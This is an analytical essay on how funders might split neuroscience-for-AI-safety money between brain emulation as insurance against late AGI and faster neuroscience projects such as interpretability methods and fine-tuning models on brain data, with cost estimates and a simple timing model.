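# How to divide neuroscience-for-safety funding between short and long AI timelines

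## What neuroscience for AI safety is, and what a funder has to decide

Neuroscience for AI safety is brain research funded in the hope of making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) less dangerous. Its most ambitious version aims to copy a human brain into software. More modest work draws on brains for data, methods and design ideas that engineers could apply to AI within a few years. A funder with a fixed sum has to choose between these and decide whether the money would do more in alignment research that doesn't involve brains. The choice would be easier if the funder knew when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

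Funders have faced this choice for some years. In May 2024 the Foresight Institute, which gives grants for early-stage technology, brought about sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders to Berkeley, California. Rao reports in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) that people had come to expect AGI sooner, and that participants looked for brain-copying methods that could succeed in the shorter time left.

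An AI timeline is an estimate of how long it will take for AGI to arrive. Nobody knows the year, so a sensible timeline spreads probability across many years, perhaps with some on the next three years and some on the 2050s. Short timelines here mean AGI within about 5 years, medium timelines about 5 to 15 years, and long timelines anything later. Forecasters also disagree about what counts as AGI, so forecasts with different dates do not always contradict each other.

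### What the money can buy

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces a particular brain's working closely enough to behave as that brain would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model would imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none.

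The hope for safety rests on those internal causes. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives two main reasons for this hope: an emulation could inherit human motives, and people have long experience of understanding human minds. But it also notes that the motives might not survive in such a strange digital environment, and that humans can be selfish and cruel.

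Early neuroscience results are findings, data or tools from neuroscience that could help AI safety before anyone emulates a human brain. Researchers might train AI systems on brain recordings so that the systems represent the world more as people do, or interpret artificial networks with the methods neuroscientists use on living ones. Early results also include partial brain emulation, a working model of some part or aspect of a brain. Catalin Mitelut, a Foresight grantee whom Rao lists, works on cloning animals in software from very precise records of their behaviour. On the definition above, a model that matches only behaviour is a simulation, and it is an open question whether that is good enough for safety.

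Mainstream alignment research is work on making present-day kinds of AI system do what people intend. It includes interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a trained network), training methods, and evaluation. It needs no advance in biology, since researchers can test ideas directly on existing systems. However, methods that work on today's systems may not work on far more capable ones.

### Scanning and functionalization

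Emulation requires two separate achievements. One is scanning, which means reading out which neurons in a brain connect to which, and how strongly. The resulting map is called a connectome, and the research that makes such maps is called connectomics. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the usual method, in which technicians fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Electron microscopes show shapes well but reveal little chemistry, such as which receptors sit at a synapse (the junction between two neurons). That chemistry helps determine how strongly the synapse acts. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, swells the tissue in a gel until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and it preserves molecular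 labels.

Functionalization means finding the rules by which neurons compute and change, so that a scanned brain can run as a model. A scan without these rules is like a circuit diagram that omits how the components respond to current. There is good evidence that knowing the wiring is not enough. In the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi and colleagues activated single neurons with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also influence one another chemically outside their synapses. Such measurements are hard to obtain. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of the brain in a larval zebrafish and about half the nervous system in the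 worm.

Functionalization is harder at longer timescales. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs over a few milliseconds, but they know much less about how synapses strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear over hours and weeks. These changes, called plasticity, are a large part of learning. To work out their rules, researchers would need to observe the same synapses before and after a change, but a scan that destroys the tissue can record them only once.

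Most brain models therefore keep their connection strengths fixed. Activity can circulate in such a model for a while, but it causes no lasting change. An emulated person with fixed connections might answer a question sensibly but not remember it the next day. This greatly limits the model's use for safety, because someone who cannot learn cannot carry out a research project over several weeks or get to know an unfamiliar AI system well enough to supervise it. Researchers also couldn't use the model to study how a person's values develop with reflection. They could still use it to study brief reactions, but that would be much less valuable.

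### Where emulation stands at the end of 2026

The worm is the natural place to start because it has only about 300 neurons and its connectome dates from 1986. Even so, the work of modelling it is unfinished. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026), an essay in a neuroscience magazine, still proposes the worm as the testbed for a first real attempt at building a whole brain from its molecular parts. The most advanced model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has 136 detailed neurons and a simulated body with 96 muscles, and it moves towards a chemical attractant with the worm's zigzag gait. Its builders adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The connection strengths then stay fixed, whereas a living worm learns to associate smells with food or harm. The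 model also doesn't copy any individual worm. As many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and the 1986 map combined pieces of five animals.

Progress on the fruit fly has been much faster, at least in scanning. A map of a female's whole brain appeared in 2024. In June 2026 *Nature* published another map. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* explains that it traces how the central nervous system interacts with the rest of the body. A map of a male's complete central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons, followed in September. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from MRC LMB, the British laboratory that co-led the work, puts the human labour at the equivalent of 44 years. *A connectomics milestone*, from Google Research, another partner,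 calls the male map the largest brain map to date.

Whether anyone can run a fly on a computer is more contentious. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" one, and showed a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to groom, and eating. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the system works. Virtual food or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in a model of about 140,000 simplified neurons, wired according to the 2024 map. The program computes the brain's response over 15 milliseconds. A handful of the neurons that carry signals from brain to body (a real fly has over a thousand) then determine commands such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, which the builders had trained to imitate real flies, turn the commands into leg movements, which change what the virtual fly senses next. The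 company acknowledges that the model largely lacks plasticity, learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger.

Critics at the University of Washington, led by Bing Wen Brunton, connected a simulated worm connectome to a fly body and used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, until the hybrid walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports the experiment. In the same article, Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, concedes that his company's fly is not a full copy. The Carboncopies Foundation, which exists to promote brain emulation and so has no obvious motive to belittle it, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the walking comes from the body model, with the connectome serving as a switch. The foundation proposes testing instead whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living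 fly's.

Brunton's hybrid shows that lifelike walking is very weak evidence for the brain model behind it, but not that Eon's brain model is worthless. Zanichelli and colleagues note that an earlier version without a body, by Shiu and colleagues, predicted neural responses in the circuits for feeding and grooming. Those predictions are stronger evidence for the model than the video is. There is little to report on learning. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* describes a hobby project of September 2026 that connected a simulation of the male fly's network to a video game. Its developer used two dopamine cells to signal damage, to see whether the network would learn to play better. But he also chose which cells would trigger which commands, so even a success would be weak evidence about how a fly learns.

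No complete connectome exists for the mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. The largest dense reconstruction covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain's volume, and contains roughly 120,000 neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, current projects aim at ten cubic millimetres. MRC LMB was still listing the mouse among future targets in September 2026. In late 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners simulated a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the Fugaku supercomputer. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*, the team built the model from databases of cell types and connections. It therefore represents a plausible generic cortex, not the exact wiring of any individual mouse.

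The human brain has 86 billion neurons. The largest sample imaged at the resolution of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in it. Supercomputers have run networks approaching the size of the human brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe these as feasibility tests with simplified biology. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote that survey, expects the first emulation of a human brain within decades rather than years. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he also writes that he took up the subject mainly to limit the risks of AI, and that the speed of AI development has made him less certain of that motive.

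### Why timing decides the matter

Schons's doubt applies to every grant a funder considers, because each has an earliest date at which it could produce useful results. If a programme needs twenty years and AGI arrives in eight, its results come too late to influence how people build AGI. The money may still benefit medicine or basic science, but it won't have helped with safety. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about emulation, saying that work on it could be extremely valuable for someone who is pessimistic about other forms of AI, provided that the research makes emulation substantially more likely to come first.

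Because a timeline is a spread of probabilities, the loss is usually partial. If a funder thinks AGI has a 30 percent chance of taking longer than fifteen years, then by that estimate a fifteen-year programme has at most a 30 percent chance of finishing in time. A moratorium, an enforced halt to the development of more capable AI, could raise that chance by giving slow research time to finish. The decision also depends on leverage, meaning how much a given effort improves the outcome if a given timeline turns out to be correct. A programme that is useless under short timelines could still deserve money, despite a low chance of finishing in time, if its leverage under long ones is high enough.

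Two ideas from economics are also useful here, marginal return and opportunity cost. A student has exams in chemistry and history. Her first hour of chemistry revision earns her ten extra marks, the second six, the third three and the fourth one. The marginal return is what the next hour adds, so by the fourth hour it has fallen to one mark, even though her average is still five marks per hour. The opportunity cost of that fourth hour is the marks she would have gained by spending it on history. Any chemistry revision she does after the chemistry exam earns her no marks.

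The claim that connectomics has made great progress for the money describes the average return on past spending. The next million dollars could do far less if laboratories cannot hire people to do the work, or far more if it removes a bottleneck. The opportunity cost of that money is what its best other use would have achieved. This includes people's time, since a scientist tracing neurons in a fly is not studying the inside of a language model. How much this matters depends on talent fungibility, which is how easily researchers can move between neuroscience and alignment research without losing productivity.

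Funders need a common unit to compare such different projects. One candidate is basis points per billion dollars, which measures how many hundredths of a percentage point of existential risk each billion dollars removes. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. At one basis point per billion, spending a billion dollars would lower a 10 percent risk to 9.99 percent.

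## The case for funding brain emulation as insurance against late AI

A funder who thinks AGI will probably arrive before emulation can still want to fund emulation as insurance in case AI comes late, either because it proves harder than expected or because governments halt it. The argument is that an emulated person would start with human values, so if emulation came first, people would have a software intelligence they had some grounds to trust. Some of the research takes years, however much anyone spends on it later, and few others are paying for it, so a fairly small amount of funding now provides this insurance.

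### The older argument and its critics

The argument predates the current AI boom. In 2010, funding research into designing a friendly AI from scratch was popular among people who worried about AI. Advocates of emulation replied that copying a mind that already works would be more straightforward and less risky, and that progress towards it would improve humanity's odds of survival. More ambitious advocates imagined emulations that would run fast enough to spend very long periods of subjective time designing a safe AI, and would also keep AI development everywhere at a safe pace.

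Critics at the time largely agreed that it would be better for emulation to arrive before AI, but they doubted that emulation was the best use of the next dollar, because more funding may barely change which arrives first. They also argued that if the theory behind safe AI takes decades and is hard to speed up, it needs early money more than brain scanning does. 80,000 Hours counts it in emulation's favour that researchers would emulate simpler animals first, so society could see the technology coming and prepare. The critics argued that such warning would probably also bring in other funders, so a far-sighted donor's early money would add less.

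The Foresight Institute took up the argument again in May 2023, a year before its Berkeley workshop, when it brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire to discuss whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation enough to matter. The meeting's report, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), describes software intelligence that would be "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". It also lists conditions: AGI must not be extremely close, extra effort must be able to speed up emulation a great deal, and the speed-up must not create new dangers. Very little money followed. Participants voted on project proposals, and the three winners received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. The largest grant went towards another workshop to write a survey of imaging methods.

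Other donors also favor funding emulation, but because they doubt that alignment research will succeed in time. They look for slow biological projects that would be useful if there were an AI winter (a long slump in AI funding and progress) or a regulatory pause. But if emulation has a chance only when someone halts AI, campaigning for the halt may be a better use of the money, especially since the AI models available just before a pause could speed up emulation research afterwards. This argument is weaker if campaigns for a pause already have plenty of money, or if a funder can't legally or practically support them.

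### Dalrymple's plan for an emulation before 2040

The most concrete proposal came from David Dalrymple, an Oxford researcher who writes as davidad and spoke at the 2023 workshop. Later that year he discussed it in an online dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, with Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for emulation, and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment. Dalrymple called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads (emulations of particular people) before 2040, "given unlimited funding". The dialogue's host said the plan was appealing because it would run alignment researchers faster, while most plans try to slow AI down or make those researchers more productive.

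Dalrymple argues that a brain scan can ignore most of what is in a cell, including the machinery that regulates its genes, but must capture the membranes and synapses in detail. He reasons that people react within a fraction of a second, so individual neurons must respond even faster. In that time a chemical can cross a synapse but can't travel much further, so the rest of fast thinking must be electrical, and voltages in tissue exist only across membranes. The scan must capture more than the shape of the membranes and synapses, because proteins in the membrane turn chemical signals into electrical ones, and he would bet that at least dozens of kinds behave differently enough to matter.

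This explains the choice of methods in *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-Year AI Timelines* (Dalrymple, 2023). Dalrymple rejects electron microscopy with lipid stains and favours expansion microscopy with fluorescent antibodies, which attach to particular proteins and make them visible. Machines would slice a preserved brain and distribute the pieces among many microscopes working in parallel. Separately, researchers would experiment on living slices of human brain and on organoids, small pieces of human nerve tissue grown from cells in a laboratory. They would record the activity of an organoid's neurons, then cut up the organoid and scan it. With enough pairs of recordings and scans, an AI model could learn to predict how living neurons behave from what dead ones look like, and could fill in the missing parameters for a whole brain.

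The host put the cost of brain emulation at about $500 billion over fifteen years. When asked for his arithmetic on the imaging alone, Dalrymple estimated on the spot that it would cost about $120 billion. The human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres, or about 1.9 cubic metres after swelling elevenfold in each direction. One microscope images about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so the whole volume would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds. Finishing in ten years would require about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each.

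He then made the same estimate for X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, and arrived at only $3 billion for 300 beamlines. That figure assumes a tenfold gain in speed that nobody has yet achieved. Because X-ray imaging can distinguish very few chemical labels, it also depends on a guess that the shape and size of a synapse reveal which proteins it contains. To test this, researchers would first have to apply the slow chemical method to samples from every part of the brain. A fortyfold difference in cost therefore depends on a question that a much smaller study could answer, which is one of the better arguments for spending something early, even for a funder who would never pay for the full project.

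Sandberg worried most that the project would fail to use living tissue, scans and simulations to correct one another. Researchers might keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fitted the data, with no clear idea of what to test next. Thiergart suspected that some processes operate only at the level of the whole brain, and that slices and organoids would therefore mislead. She also questioned whether the argument from speed excludes glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, since they affect how signals travel. As a warning about pace, she noted that groups had been trying to emulate the worm for more than ten years without finishing, though with few people and little money. Dalrymple himself gave membrane proteins about a 70 percent chance of proving an obstacle, and glia about 30 percent.

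A comment beneath the dialogue, evidently by Dalrymple, damages the safety case more than any of these doubts. He expected that uploads from any process he knew of would be unable to learn or form memories. They might still be useful if people can split hard problems into many short tasks that require no lasting learning, an idea called factored cognition, but he was very unsure that this is possible. He didn't think even uploads with full plasticity would save the world, and gave this as part of the reason he was no longer working on uploading. His comment is good evidence that technical success would not be enough, though it is weak evidence about whether his plan would work technically.

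### Dates and costs

Some speakers at the 2023 workshop were more hopeful than Dalrymple. According to the Foresight Institute, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years and thought scanning one would take a year and cost less than $100 million. More than three years later, nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, so uploading a human brain by 2028 now looks very unlikely.

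Schons gives more careful estimates in his Asimov Press essay accompanying the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. When he first heard people discuss emulation in 2023, he found the idea absurd. That year the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that mapping the wiring of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million might be enough. He credits three advances: expansion microscopy, a method from the non-profit E11 Bio that gives each neuron its own colour code, and PATHFINDER, a Google Research tracing tool that cuts human correction about eightyfold.

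A wiring map is only one ingredient of an emulation, however. For working emulations Schons offers these figures, which he calls optimistic:

| Brain | Cost | Date | If things go worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | About $100 million | Within three to eight years | No separate range |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Ten times the cost, ten years later |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

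The mouse and human figures assume that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. With the error bars included, a human emulation might cost hundreds of billions of dollars and arrive at any time up to the late 2090s. Even the optimistic date is more than twenty years away, so on Schons's figures, emulation would help only if AI timelines are long.

Schons's estimate of "tens of billions" of dollars for a complete human emulation may be too low. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report, shows the cost of mapping one neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. At $1 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $86 billion to map. Schons himself extrapolates from the mouse to about $100 billion for a first human wiring map at today's equipment prices. His lower figure for a complete emulation therefore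 requires prices to keep falling for another two decades, which is plausible given the record but not something to count on. Readers can test other assumptions with the Budget Guesstimator, a cost calculator that Zanichelli and colleagues published with the report.

### What an earlier emulation is worth

Suppose emulation would arrive in year T without a grant, and the grant brings it forward by d years. Let F(t) be the probability that AGI has arrived by year t. If AGI arrives before year T − d, emulation comes second with or without the grant. If AGI arrives after year T, emulation comes first either way. The grant changes the order only when AGI arrives between the two dates, and the probability of that is

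F(T) − F(T − d).

As an invented example, let T be 2060 and let the grant save five years. Suppose a funder thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2055 and an 85 percent chance that it arrives by 2060. The grant then has a 5 percent chance of putting emulation first, which is the chance that AGI arrives between those two dates. Crediting the grant with the full 20 percent chance that AGI arrives after 2055 would overstate its effect, because in three quarters of those futures AGI arrives after 2060, when emulation would have come first without the grant.

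Smaller grants are easier to assess by the year. The funder in the example puts a 5 percent probability on AGI arriving in a five-year period, or about 1 percent per year, so a grant that speeds up emulation by three months has about a quarter of a percent chance of changing whether emulation or AGI comes first. The value of the grant depends on how likely AGI is to arrive close to the date when emulation would otherwise be ready. A funder who is confident that AGI will come very early or very late should therefore see little value in hurrying, at least by this measure.

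Nobody knows T, and Schons's range for it covers half a century, so the grant's chance of changing whether emulation or AGI arrives first has to be averaged over possible dates. If emulation is equally likely to be due in 2050, 2070 or 2090, and AGI has an 8, 3 and 1 percent chance, respectively, of arriving in the five years before each date, that average is 4 percent. A moratorium would alter all these numbers by moving probability from the near future to the years after it might collapse. The estimate therefore depends heavily on forecasts of late or slowed AI.

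The formula leaves out the length of emulation's lead over AGI. It counts a one-month lead as a full success, although an emulation that arrived so late would achieve almost nothing. Even if emulation would have come first anyway, five extra years would be valuable because emulated researchers would have longer to work on safety. This second effect might be the larger one for a funder who expects a long moratorium.

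### What else must go right

Coming first is worthless unless several other things are also true. Emulation must work well enough to be useful for safety, people must use it well, and the speed-up must be one that would not have happened anyway. To continue the example with invented figures, suppose that the first has a probability of 40 percent and the other two have 50 percent each, given everything before them. Multiplying by the original 5 percent gives

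0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005,

or half of one percent. If emulation removes 10 percentage points of existential risk in the futures where all this goes right, the expected reduction is 0.05 percentage points, which is 5 basis points. If saving the five years costs $5 billion, the funder is buying one basis point per billion dollars. Halving any of the probabilities halves the result, and rough estimates of this kind find most of the value in futures with a moratorium.

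The 40 percent chance of emulation working covers computing power as well as biology. Schons estimates that running a human brain with the simplest possible model neurons would take about 20,000 graphics processors, which would spend most of their time moving data around. More realistic neurons would need far more. A commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* calculated from a rough figure for the world's computing power at the time that it could run fewer than 10,000 emulations with simple spiking neurons, or at most one with detailed electrical models of each cell. More computing power is available now, but nobody knows which level of detail an emulated researcher would need. A few emulations would do little for safety if running them cost far more than employing human researchers.

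It is even harder to predict whether emulations would be used well. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects mainly that the research could hasten more dangerous kinds of AI. It grants that an emulation would be "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI, in a sense", but warns that an emulated person could become extremely powerful while losing touch with the rest of humanity. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could coordinate very well, which might help the world solve problems that need international cooperation, but they could also override everyone else's values. A society could therefore lose human values even if its emulations started with them.

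It is also unclear whose values the emulation would have. Schons expects that researchers will have to combine data from many individuals, so the first emulations will be generic brains without any particular person's memories or personality. The safety argument usually imagines a careful, well-known scientist whom colleagues already trust. A generic brain would have no such track record, so its makers would have to learn what it is like by observing it, as people do with AI systems. They might find a humanlike mind easier to read, since, as Sandberg says in the dialogue, human minds that go wrong usually do so in ways that people recognise.

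The remaining condition is that nobody else would have produced the same speed-up. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards emulation, and argues that one person's presence or absence can change the course of so small a field. This supports the claim that emulation is neglected, but medical and government funders already pay for much of the underlying science. The US National Institutes of Health began a programme in 2023 to scan about one thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to prepare for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. A donor who pays for more mouse scanning may advance that programme slightly or may only replace money it would have spent. Work that is useful for emulation but for little else is a safer choice.

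### Why not wait until AI turns out to be late?

If AI arrives late, there will still be time to fund emulation, so a funder could keep the money until then. The case for waiting is quite strong because equipment will be cheaper, AI tools short of AGI will be better, and the funder will know more about whether anyone needs emulation. Supporters of early funding have to identify work that takes years, where later funding can't make up for the lost time.

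Most of the scanning doesn't qualify. Dalrymple's 600,000 microscopes would finish in ten years, and by the same arithmetic 1.2 million would finish in five. Microscopes bought later would be cheaper and better. Tracing the wiring is largely a software problem, and AI has been speeding it up since 2017. The dialogue includes a ranking of the other steps by how soon AI could help with them. After tracing come modelling how neurons behave, taking images more efficiently, engineering the microscopes, and finally planning the manufacture of so many machines and maintaining them. The participants thought building equipment, running experiments and working out what the project had missed would be hardest to speed up.

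Schons agrees that AI will help enormously in places, but he doubts that the gains will multiply across the whole project. The project has dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve handling tissue at a pace set by chemistry and physics. Fixing, swelling and staining a brain takes weeks. Neurons grown in a dish need roughly one to three months to mature before an experiment can start, and animals in studies of long-term learning need time to learn. Schons adds that much of the skill is tacit and takes years of laboratory practice to acquire. He also mentions expensive equipment and the ethics of using human brain tissue, but money or political will could remove these obstacles fairly quickly, so they support his argument less than the others do.

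No single biological delay is very long. With unlimited equipment and superintelligent help, the delays might add up to only a year or so. They become serious when a problem takes many rounds of experiments. If it takes ten rounds of six months each, the work takes five years on any budget. A well-funded laboratory can test more ideas in each round, which may reduce the number of rounds, but it can't design the second round before seeing the results of the first.

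Researchers at Harvard, Google Research and the Janelia research campus spent about five years trying to record the activity of a larval zebrafish's brain and then map the wiring of the same brain. Schons reports that they needed hundreds of attempts to record 70,000 neurons in one fish during behavioural tasks and scan its tissue afterwards. The project had cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the wiring was still not fully traced when he wrote. He expects later datasets to be much cheaper. Correcting the tracing was the most laborious part, and better software should shorten it. The hundreds of attempts matter more to an early funder, because later teams should not have to repeat most of them.

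Schons suggests a first stage of more experiments like these. About $100 million would go towards recording and scanning many insect or fish brains and building models from them, to learn which measurements improve an emulation. He also recommends a series of increasingly large studies, probably costing tens of millions of dollars, on predicting neural activity from the structure and chemistry of dead tissue. Researchers can't record every neuron in a living mammal's brain, so a human emulation probably depends on such a method, and he finds it surprisingly underexplored. Dalrymple's list of projects for a first billion dollars overlaps with this. It includes labelling membrane proteins, growing organoids, training models on the results and finishing the worm emulation. It also includes a dedicated synchrotron beamline and robotic assembly lines for microscopes, though at least the assembly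 lines could wait.

How much time such an early start would save depends on what limits emulation while AI is delayed. If a moratorium began and governments then spent heavily on emulation, money would no longer be the limit, and the finishing date would depend mainly on when the slow rounds of experiments had begun. A modest programme that started five years earlier could then bring emulation forward by several years. If AI progressed slowly without a moratorium and no government took an interest, the project would still lack the tens of billions of dollars needed to emulate a human brain, and the early experiments would save much less time.

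## The case for funding only neuroscience that can deliver before emulation

A funder who finds emulation too slow and too expensive can still see a use for neuroscience, but would fund only projects whose results could reach AI developers before AGI arrives. Such a funder puts feasibility first and accepts smaller results than emulation promises. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), which assesses eight proposals for using brain research to make AI safer, mentions a workshop that rated emulation as potentially the most useful neuroscience approach and also the least feasible.

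### How funders have acted on short timelines

The Amaranth Foundation, which funds neuroscience and longevity research, has issued a request for information on what neuroscience should do if frontier-scale AGI arrives within about three years. Few laboratory projects could deliver results in that time. The foundation also published the survey by Mineault and colleagues, three of whom worked there. In its description of the survey, reproduced in the grants directory Granted AI, the foundation claims that the research it covers could speed up drastically in under seven years. A project that took most of those seven years would finish far too late if AGI arrived in three.

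One response is to make neuroscience faster. The Amaranth Foundation's 2026 post *Building AI Neuroscience* discusses AI agents that do neuroscience research and what funders should pay for first. Such agents could speed up the analysis of recordings and the planning of experiments, but the progress that makes them useful also brings AGI closer.

In 2023, the Foresight Institute launched a grant programme of $1 million to $1.2 million a year for neglected approaches to AI safety, partly because of the possibility of shorter timelines. The programme covered neurotechnology, computer security and research on interactions between many AI systems. In *Exciting announcement launching our grant for underexplored approaches to AI safety*, the institute argued that faster progress on emulation, and on cheaper "lo-fi" uploading, could change the order in which technologies arrive. It later described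 lo-fi emulations as models that simulate human-like cognition without copying the brain's full structure. They could be ready much sooner than full emulations, but they might match a person's behaviour without sharing the motives behind it.

The programme has since grown. *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*, a notice for its September 2025 deadline, lists $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year across four areas, in grants of $10,000 to more than $300,000. Grants of this size can fund pilot studies and small teams. One project with seed funding from the Foresight Institute aims to control and measure how every neuron in the worm *C. elegans* responds to its inputs. The institute presents this as groundwork for more predictable and controllable AI. The measurements would help with functionalization, but it is hard to see how they would change language model training in the next few years.

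Funders should also be wary of projects labeled as AI safety work. *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*, a newsletter article on neurotechnology funding, includes advice to frame new projects for donors who worry about AGI and want action within months. Some of those projects will be ordinary neuroscience with only the description changed. A donor could ask applicants what they would do differently if AI safety were not the goal.

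### Interpretability with neuroscience methods

The quickest proposal needs no new brain recordings. Neuroscientists have long inferred what a network of cells is doing from its activity, and researchers can use their methods on artificial networks. Mineault and colleagues count interpretability among the few areas where neuroscience has already helped AI safety. In its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*, the Foresight Institute asks for more such work, such as circuit tracing and representational similarity analysis.

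To use representational similarity analysis, a researcher might give a model 100 sentences and record the activity of one layer for each. She then calculates how similar the activity is for every pair of sentences, which gives 4,950 numbers. She can do the same for another model, or for a person in a brain scanner, and check whether the two sets of numbers agree. She doesn't need to match individual units to individual neurons. If people's brains respond very differently to honest advice and flattery but the model's activity is almost the same for both, its developer can investigate why.

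This comparison can reveal a difference between two systems, but not whether the difference affects what the model does. To test that, researchers have to alter the activity and watch the output, which is much easier in software than in an animal, so useful results could come within a year or two. The main shortage is probably of people who know both neuroscience and AI well. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a US National Science Foundation workshop, still describes the two fields as "only loosely interconnected". A neuroscience funder could pay for neuroscientists to spend time in interpretability teams, since much of the remaining work is mainstream alignment research.

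### Fine-tuning AI on brain data

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers often fine-tune models using people's ratings of their answers, which show what someone preferred but not why. Two raters might approve of the same answer, one because it is correct and the other because it flatters her. Mineault and colleagues suggest that brain recordings could reveal such differences. They think this is most promising where people struggle to explain their decisions, as in moral judgement, and where behaviour can hide a mental state, such as malice.

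In the simplest version, researchers record the brain activity of people listening to stories or making decisions, then train the model so that its internal activity matches or predicts the recordings. Moussa and colleagues did this with three families of speech models, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. The models came to rely less on low-level features of sound and improved at tasks such as recognising speech, but these are gains in language processing rather than safety. Mineault and colleagues report only one study closer to safety, which had a null result. In that study, researchers fine-tuned large language models on fMRI recordings from people making moral decisions.

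They think the study may have had too little data, and recommend recording a few people for at least tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds. The Courtois Neuromod project has already recorded people watching about 50 hours of the sitcom *Friends*. Even those recordings may contain less usable information than their length suggests. The best fMRI decoder in the survey extracted about 7 bits per second, so 50 hours would yield about 1.25 million bits, equivalent to 156,000 characters of plain text, though better decoders might extract more.

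Electrodes inside the brain reached 13 bits per second in one speech study, but they require surgery. Ordinary behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second by one estimate, and speech about 39, and both are far cheaper to collect. Mineault and colleagues therefore say that researchers should first find a use for which brain data is better than behavioural data. Brain data could be better if it revealed information that behaviour can't, or if a recording method delivered more bits per dollar.

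Behavioural data is a strong competitor to brain data. In one study, which used no brain scans, researchers asked people which two of three images were most alike. They trained a model on these judgements, used it to generate many more, and fine-tuned other vision models on the generated judgements. The fine-tuned models performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images and learned new categories from fewer examples.

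A good next step would be a larger version of the moral-decision study, with a control model fine-tuned only on the same people's answers. If existing recordings were enough, the study might take two or three years. A second null result wouldn't rule out the idea, but it would be a good reason not to pay for hundreds of hours of new scans.

### Models trained on neural recordings

Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. In an example from Mineault and colleagues, a classifier labels an altered photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave. Such images are called adversarial examples, and language models have similar weaknesses. A sensory digital twin is an artificial network that predicts how an animal's neurons respond to what it sees or hears. If animals resist such changes because of how their brains represent images, an AI system that represents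 images the same way might resist them too.

For animals, the necessary recordings are nearly within reach. From ten earlier studies, Mineault and colleagues fitted the curve

FEVE = σ(a log t + c).

FEVE is the fraction of the explainable variation in a neuron's responses that the model predicts, t is the recording time, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constants a and c are estimated from the data. By this estimate, reaching an FEVE of 80 percent takes about 3 hours of recording in a macaque's primary visual cortex, 8 hours in a mouse's, and 26 hours in V4, a later stage of macaque vision.

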